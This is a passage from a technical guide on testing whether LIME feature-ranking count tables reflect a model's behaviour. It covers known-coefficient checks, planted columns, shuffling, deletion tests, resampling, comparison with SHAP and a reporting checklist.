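The relative gains in fit are large, but even the best surrogate explains only 17% of the variation in the model's outputs, so a count table based on these weights would still be weak evidence about local influences. Each method's R² is also measured on its own copies, so part of the gain could arise because CoLIME's copies are easier to fit. Bacevicius and colleagues add that the method helps little when features are only weakly related.

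They also tried a nearest-neighbour surrogate, which predicts from the most similar copies instead of fitting a line, and so has no weights to rank. Its R² was at least 0.58, so the linear form of the surrogate may limit the fit more than the copies do.

Realistic copies also have a drawback. When LIME samples columns independently, a column that the model doesn't use gets zero weight apart from noise. Suppose the model uses annual income and ignores monthly income. If the two always move together in the copies, their effects can't be separated, and LIME's ridge penalty splits the weight evenly between them. The unused column can then appear in the count table. Amoukou and Brunel describe this well-known trade-off as one between being "true to the data" and "true to the model". Independent copies are better for learning which columns the model uses, and realistic copies are better for learning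 how predictions vary among real cases.

Since no setting avoids all of these errors, it is worth rebuilding the count table for a hundred or so cases under several settings, such as smaller bins, copies drawn around the case, copies from similar real rows, and merged duplicates. If income's rate stays near 80% throughout, it doesn't depend much on those choices. If it falls to 30% under one of them, the analyst should report that range. All of these versions still fit a linear surrogate, though, so they could all miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

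## Checking the ranking against the model

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) warn that LIME explanations can't be combined into a global importance score. They base this on the 2019 deletion experiment with text, in which one way of pooling the weights did badly but two others did well. So it makes more sense to test a particular table than to reject all such tables. Rebuilding the table under other LIME settings isn't a sufficient test, because it only compares LIME with itself.

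### What the ranking should match

A test needs a definition of overall importance, and there are at least three:

- effect on the output: how far the predictions move when the feature changes;
- effect on accuracy: how much worse the predictions get without the feature;
- share of cases affected: how often the feature makes a noticeable difference.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes a feature's effect on a model's output from its effect on the model's accuracy. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the output's variance a feature accounts for, while permutation importance measures its effect on the model's errors.

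The ten-case example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose each LIME weight equals the drop in the predicted class's probability when the feature is removed. In the six cases where A leads, removing A lowers that probability from 0.70 to 0.40. In the four cases where D leads, removing D lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05. Each of these removals flips the prediction, and no other removal does. Suppose also that the model is right in five of the six A cases but only two of the four D cases.

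| Feature | Average change in output | Accuracy lost | Cases where the output moves by at least 0.10 | Count at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 40 points | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0.39 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D ranks first by effect on the output and fourth by share of cases. Removing it doesn't change accuracy, because two correct predictions become wrong and two wrong ones become correct. The occurrence count is closest to the share of cases, but the two differ for C, which moves the output in every case yet never reaches the top two.

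Other definitions of importance give D different scores. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a measure by Oh, the share of correct predictions that become wrong when the analyst shuffles the feature. By this measure, A scores 71% and D scores 29%. *AICO* (2025) uses the median change in predictive performance across cases, so a feature that matters greatly in a minority of cases can score close to zero.

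LIME doesn't use the correct answers. In the terms of *Rule of Thumb* (2026), it measures the output's sensitivity to a feature, not the feature's predictiveness. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), an application of machine learning to topology, notes that the features with the highest local sensitivity often aren't the ones that matter most for accuracy. A count table therefore can't be relied on to show which features the model needs to be accurate.

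### Five tests and their cost

A count table for 1,000 cases takes 5 million predictions, at 5,000 copies per case. With 16 columns, the tests below need this many more from the same model:

| Test | Extra predictions |
|---|---|
| Run the same code on a model with known coefficients | none |
| Plant an irrelevant and a decisive column, using 30 cases | 150,000 |
| Shuffle each column ten times | 160,000 |
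| Delete columns in table order and in 20 random orders | 336,000 |
| Rebuild the table on 1,000 new cases | 5 million |

### A model with known coefficients

For this test, the analyst replaces the model with a linear formula over the same columns, leaves the rest of the code unchanged and rebuilds the count table. Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear models gives the weight LIME should find for each feature in each case. The analyst can use those weights to work out the correct count table and compare it with LIME's. If the substitute is a logistic regression, LIME should explain its log-odds, which are linear in the features, rather than its probability.

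If the tables match apart from noise, the code is counting the right columns for the right output. A mismatch usually means either that the code has a bug, such as counting printed labels, or that there were too few copies.

The comparison should be with the calculated table, not with the coefficients. Suppose two independent, normally distributed columns have the same spread and coefficients of 3 and 2, and nothing else matters much. Each column's weight is about 3.9 times as large in an outer bin as in an inner one. The weaker column therefore ranks first whenever it is in an outer bin and the stronger one is in an inner bin. This happens in a quarter of cases, so the first places split 75 to 25. Coefficients of 3 and 1 give the same split, so even a perfect count table can fail to show how much two features' coefficients differ.

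The check also requires knowing the model's formula, not just the rule behind the data. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (2020) built datasets with known explanations, trained neural networks on them and tested LIME on the networks. One network was only 82% accurate, so it can't have learned the rule exactly. For one dataset, the study used only cases that the networks had predicted correctly, which helps, but a network can get the right answer from the wrong features. Zokaitytė's comparison of pooled weights with regression coefficients avoids this problem because the coefficients are part of the model's formula.

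Testing on a linear model can't reveal errors caused by interactions, switches between formulas or thresholds inside a bin, because a linear model has none of these. A pass also applies only to the settings tested. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show that badly chosen parameters can make LIME miss important features even when the model is linear.

### Planted features

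The analyst can plant two new columns without retraining the model $f$, by wrapping it in a new function:

$$g(x,u,v)=\tfrac12 f(x)+\tfrac12 v.$$

Here $u$ is a column that the function ignores, and $v$ is a random column of ones and zeros. LIME should always give $v$ a weight of 0.5 in absolute value. The weights of the real features are half their usual size, so for a classifier they can hardly exceed 0.5, and $v$ should rank first nearly every time. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the pipeline.

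The count for $u$ shows how often noise alone puts a column in the top k. A high count usually means that k is too large. If a real column appears no more often than $u$, its count is no evidence that the model uses it. The comparison is fairest if $u$ is a shuffled copy of a real column, because columns that rarely vary get noisier weights.

Adding a noise column to the training data is a weaker version of this test. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) did something similar with simulated data, and LIME gave a noise feature a fairly large contribution to a boosted-tree model's median prediction. LIME could have been wrong, or the model could really have learned from the noise. With the wrapper, the analyst knows that the model does not use $u$.

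*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a protocol for text. The analyst adds a telltale word to the training documents, trains the model on them, confirms that the model relies on the word, and checks whether the explanations rank it near the top.

A column is easiest to find when it acts alone and has the same effect everywhere. In a harder test, $v$ matters for only 3% of cases, or only in combination with a second planted column. LIME will probably miss some of these dependences. The analyst then learns how rare a dependence can be, or how much it can rely on other columns, before it drops out of the table.

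### Shuffling one column at a time

To test the real features, the analyst shuffles one column among the cases, leaves the others in place and runs the model again. If $x_i^{(j)}$ is case $i$ with another case's value for feature $j$, the average change in the output is

$$\Delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|f(x_i)-f(x_i^{(j)})\bigr|.$$

The same predictions also give the loss of accuracy and the share of cases whose output moves by more than some chosen amount, so one run covers all three definitions of importance. Here is how to read the results beside the count table:

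| Count | Change in output | Change in accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | large | large | The model uses the feature and needs it |
| high | large | small | The model uses it, but could manage without it |
| high | near zero | near zero | k is too large, or LIME's weight comes from unrealistic copies |
| low | large | any | The feature acts through an interaction, within a bin or in few cases |

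Shuffling a column's values can reveal features that LIME misses. For example, if two columns add 0.3 to the output only when exactly one of them is above its median, shuffling either column changes the output by 0.3 in about half of the cases, an average absolute change of 0.15.

When features carry overlapping information, accuracy can be a misleading guide to which ones a model uses. Ay Gul (2026), in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, trained four kinds of model to tell which of nine directions a person was looking in, using 31 features that summarised electrical signals recorded around the eyes. For a single decision tree, shuffling the energy of the vertical signal cut macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the nine classes, from 1.00 to 0.51. Shuffling single features made no measurable difference to the random forest's score.

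The forest must be using some of its features. Ay Gul's explanation is that many of them, such as a signal's mean, median and quartiles, carry nearly the same information, so the forest can still use the others when one is lost. Measuring the change in the forest's probabilities would have been more informative, since those can change even when the predicted class doesn't. Shuffling all the overlapping columns together would also have helped.

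Shuffled records can be as unrealistic as LIME's copies. In the loan example, real customers' income and credit limit were either both low or both high. Shuffling income gives half of the high-limit customers a low income, which raises their approval probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Income's average effect of 0.075 comes from these unrealistic combinations of income and credit limit, as did its LIME weight.

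The analyst can avoid this by shuffling income only among customers with similar credit limits. In this example, the effect is then zero. The result is a form of conditional importance, which measures what a column adds to the others. Two near-duplicate columns can therefore both score close to zero even when the model relies heavily on them.

### Deleting features in table order

The deletion test from the comparison of pooling rules also works for a count table. The analyst removes columns cumulatively, starting from the top of the table, by replacing their values with the mean or with values from other cases. If the table ranks the features well, the model's output should change sooner than when columns are removed in random orders. Near-duplicate columns cause less trouble here than when columns are shuffled one at a time, because the test eventually removes both.

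Beating random order is a weak test, though. In the 2019 experiment, even a word ranking full of common words narrowly beat random order. A stricter test is whether the table's top three features matter more together than other sets of three. With 16 columns there are only 560 sets of three, so the analyst can try them all and report where the table's set ranks.

The analyst can also keep only the top features and delete the rest. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) tests features from LIME and SHAP for both necessity and sufficiency. If deleting the top three changes the predictions a lot, but keeping only those three doesn't reproduce the original predictions, then those three features matter, but so do others.

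A failure doesn't always mean the table is wrong, because the result depends on the replacement values. Setting everyone's income to the mean hardly changes the record of an average earner. Replacing more columns also makes the records less like the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a large drop can reflect the model's poor performance on unfamiliar inputs rather than the importance of the removed features.

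Hooker and colleagues avoid the strange inputs by retraining the model after removing the top features. They then compare its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests. But, as with NormLIME's digit test, the retrained model isn't the one the table describes. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) treats refitting as a way to study the process that generated the data rather than a particular predictor.

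In Ay Gul's results, the decision tree relied so heavily on the vertical signal's energy that shuffling that feature halved the score. Yet a simple model with only two features, the mean horizontal and mean vertical signal, classified everything correctly. A model retrained without the energy feature could therefore do just as well, and a table that correctly ranked energy first for the original tree would seem wrong. Retraining on only the top features could instead make a wrong table seem right, because any table with those two means near the top could pass on this dataset, whatever the original model used.

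### A second sample

Rebuilding the table with new cases and new seeds tests whether the result repeats. With 1,000 cases in each sample, two estimates of a rate near 60% should usually differ by less than about 4 percentage points. If many features differ by more, the samples probably come from different populations, or the code reuses its seeds.

Liu and Udell use repeated samples to put a limit on how often a ranking can be right. Suppose the most common top three appears in 40% of the samples. If that is the true top three, a single sample finds it 40% of the time. Any other top three appears no more often than that, so the chance of a single sample being right is at most 40%.

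One study retrained the models on each sample, using 25 datasets with 200 trials each, and found that rankings became more stable as the models became more accurate. For a count table, it is better to keep the model fixed and change only the cases, because otherwise the true ranking may change between samples.

A match shows only that the table is repeatable, because new cases don't remove LIME's systematic errors.

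### Agreement with SHAP

Studies most often check the ranking by measuring its agreement with SHAP. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The usual global SHAP ranking sorts features by mean absolute SHAP value.

*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* treats agreement between LIME and SHAP as validation. The study's LIME ranking, pooled over 50 patients, has the same top three features as SHAP, in the same order: the heart's pumping efficiency, diabetes and age. Two random rankings of 15 features would match this way only once in 2,730 times, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. But the model is a logistic regression, and for a linear model the two methods measure almost the same thing.

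For a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ in case $i$ is $\beta_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)$, the coefficient times the distance from the column's mean. The LIME weight under quartile bins is

$$\tfrac43\,\beta_j\,(\text{average in the case's bin}-\bar x_j).$$

For any symmetric column, LIME's mean absolute score over the cases is 4/3 of SHAP's, so the two methods must rank such columns in the same order, whatever the coefficients are. The match is only approximate in the heart-failure study, where SHAP explains log-odds and LIME explains probabilities.

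The rankings first differ at fourth place, where SHAP has hypertension and LIME has anaemia. This may be partly because the two methods treat yes-or-no columns differently. If a share $q$ of patients has a condition, SHAP's average is $2q(1-q)$ times the condition's effect, while LIME's weight is the whole effect. Hypertension affects 45% of these patients and anaemia 25%, so SHAP multiplies hypertension's effect by 0.49 and anaemia's by only 0.38.

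Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*. They found a rank correlation of 0.93 between SHAP and LIME on a logistic regression, but said this was partly expected by construction. They therefore repeated the comparison on a neural network, which they call an independent check, and found a correlation of 0.97.

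This check is less independent than it looks. The study had no injury records, so Zhou and colleagues labelled athletes as high or low risk using a weighted sum of eight of the model's inputs, plus some noise. A network trained on those labels has little to learn except a linear pattern.

The stated weights are a better comparison. The largest are 0.20 for hip angle, 0.18 for knee angle, 0.15 for ankle mobility, 0.13 for landing force and 0.12 for training load. SHAP's top five features for the network are in the same order, and LIME's differ only in that ankle mobility and landing force are swapped. This is decent evidence for both methods on a nearly linear problem, although the weights describe the labels, not the network.

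Agreement can also vary a lot between models trained on the same data. In Ay Gul's study, the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.83 for the random forest, 0.81 for CatBoost, 0.72 for XGBoost and 0.24 for the decision tree. Ay Gul suggests that explanations of a single tree are less stable.

Another possible reason is that the tree ignores most of its features. Suppose it used six of the 31, and both methods ranked those six identically. Each method would put the other 25 in an arbitrary order, so the expected correlation would be only 0.48. The correlation over all the features can therefore be low even when the methods agree on every feature the tree uses. Comparing both rankings with the shuffling results would help show which was closer to the tree's behaviour.

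Overlap between top-k lists avoids this problem, but needs a correction for chance. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compares the top five features from SHAP and LIME for five models and four classes, and finds overlaps of one to four features. With 12 features, two random lists of five share about two on average, so the lowest overlaps are no better than chance.

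Before treating a disagreement as a real conflict between the methods, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. They then recommend comparing what each method treats as a missing feature and measuring the sampling error in each. A LIME table for probabilities and a SHAP ranking for log-odds would fail the first check because they explain different outputs.

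### Why two methods can share an error

SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong, because common versions of both query the model on combinations that don't occur in real data. Take a loan customer with a high income and a high credit limit, whose approval probability is 0.6. The average over all customers is 0.4. SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from other customers, so it also uses the probability of 0.9 for the non-existent customers with a low income and a high limit:

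| Known about the customer | Average approval probability |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| high income | 0.40 |
| high credit limit | 0.75 |
| both | 0.60 |

Adding income changes the average by 0 if it comes first and by −0.15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.075, compared with a LIME weight of −0.15. Both methods treat a high income as a disadvantage to the customer. If the model's output for the non-existent customers were 0.6 instead of 0.9, both methods would give income a value of zero.

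Someone could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and one common version of SHAP create, so neither explanation reveals the discrimination.

Versions of SHAP that account for correlations in the data avoid unrealistic inputs, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that they can credit a feature the model doesn't use. LIME has the same problem when its copies are realistic. If SHAP and a count table give different results for such a feature, the count table may be right.

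### What to print beside the table

Two recent proposals show what readers need to judge a feature ranking. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, covers the question, the method and the evidence. *$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists each feature's SHAP importance beside the direction of its effect and a confidence interval. It also reports how well a linear summary fits the model and how stable it is under resampling.

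Adapted to a count table, the notes could look like this for a fictional loan model:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | boosted trees with 14 columns; probability of default |
| Cases | n = 500, drawn at random from last year's applications, errors included |
| Explained class | "default" for every case |
| k and K | k = 3, fixed in advance; feature selection off, so K = 14 |
| LIME settings | quartile bins, default kernel width, 5,000 copies |
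| Seeds | five runs per case, each with its own seed |
| Intervals | 95% interval for each rate, and an interval for each rank |
| Local fidelity | median R² 0.46; below 0.20 in a tenth of cases |
| Zero-count features | five columns, listed by name as "not in the top 3" |
| Checks | known-model and planted-column tests passed; shuffling results in a separate column |
| Known problems | annual and monthly income nearly identical, so merged before ranking |

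An average alone is not enough to describe local fidelity, because the median can be good even when the surrogate fits a group of cases badly. The shuffling results belong in the same table as the counts, so that readers can see which features have a high count but little effect on the model's output.

Kim and colleagues prove that an important feature can have no overall direction, for example when the output depends on the feature's square and both high and low values raise the prediction. For such a feature, it is better to print "no single direction" than a plus or minus sign.

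Sarpong and Commey also ask for a randomisation check. For a count table, the analyst can train the same type of model on shuffled labels and rebuild the table. If the same features lead by the same margin, the ranking probably reflects the columns' distributions rather than what the model learned.

Where privacy allows, the analyst should also publish the saved weights, so that readers can redo the counts themselves.
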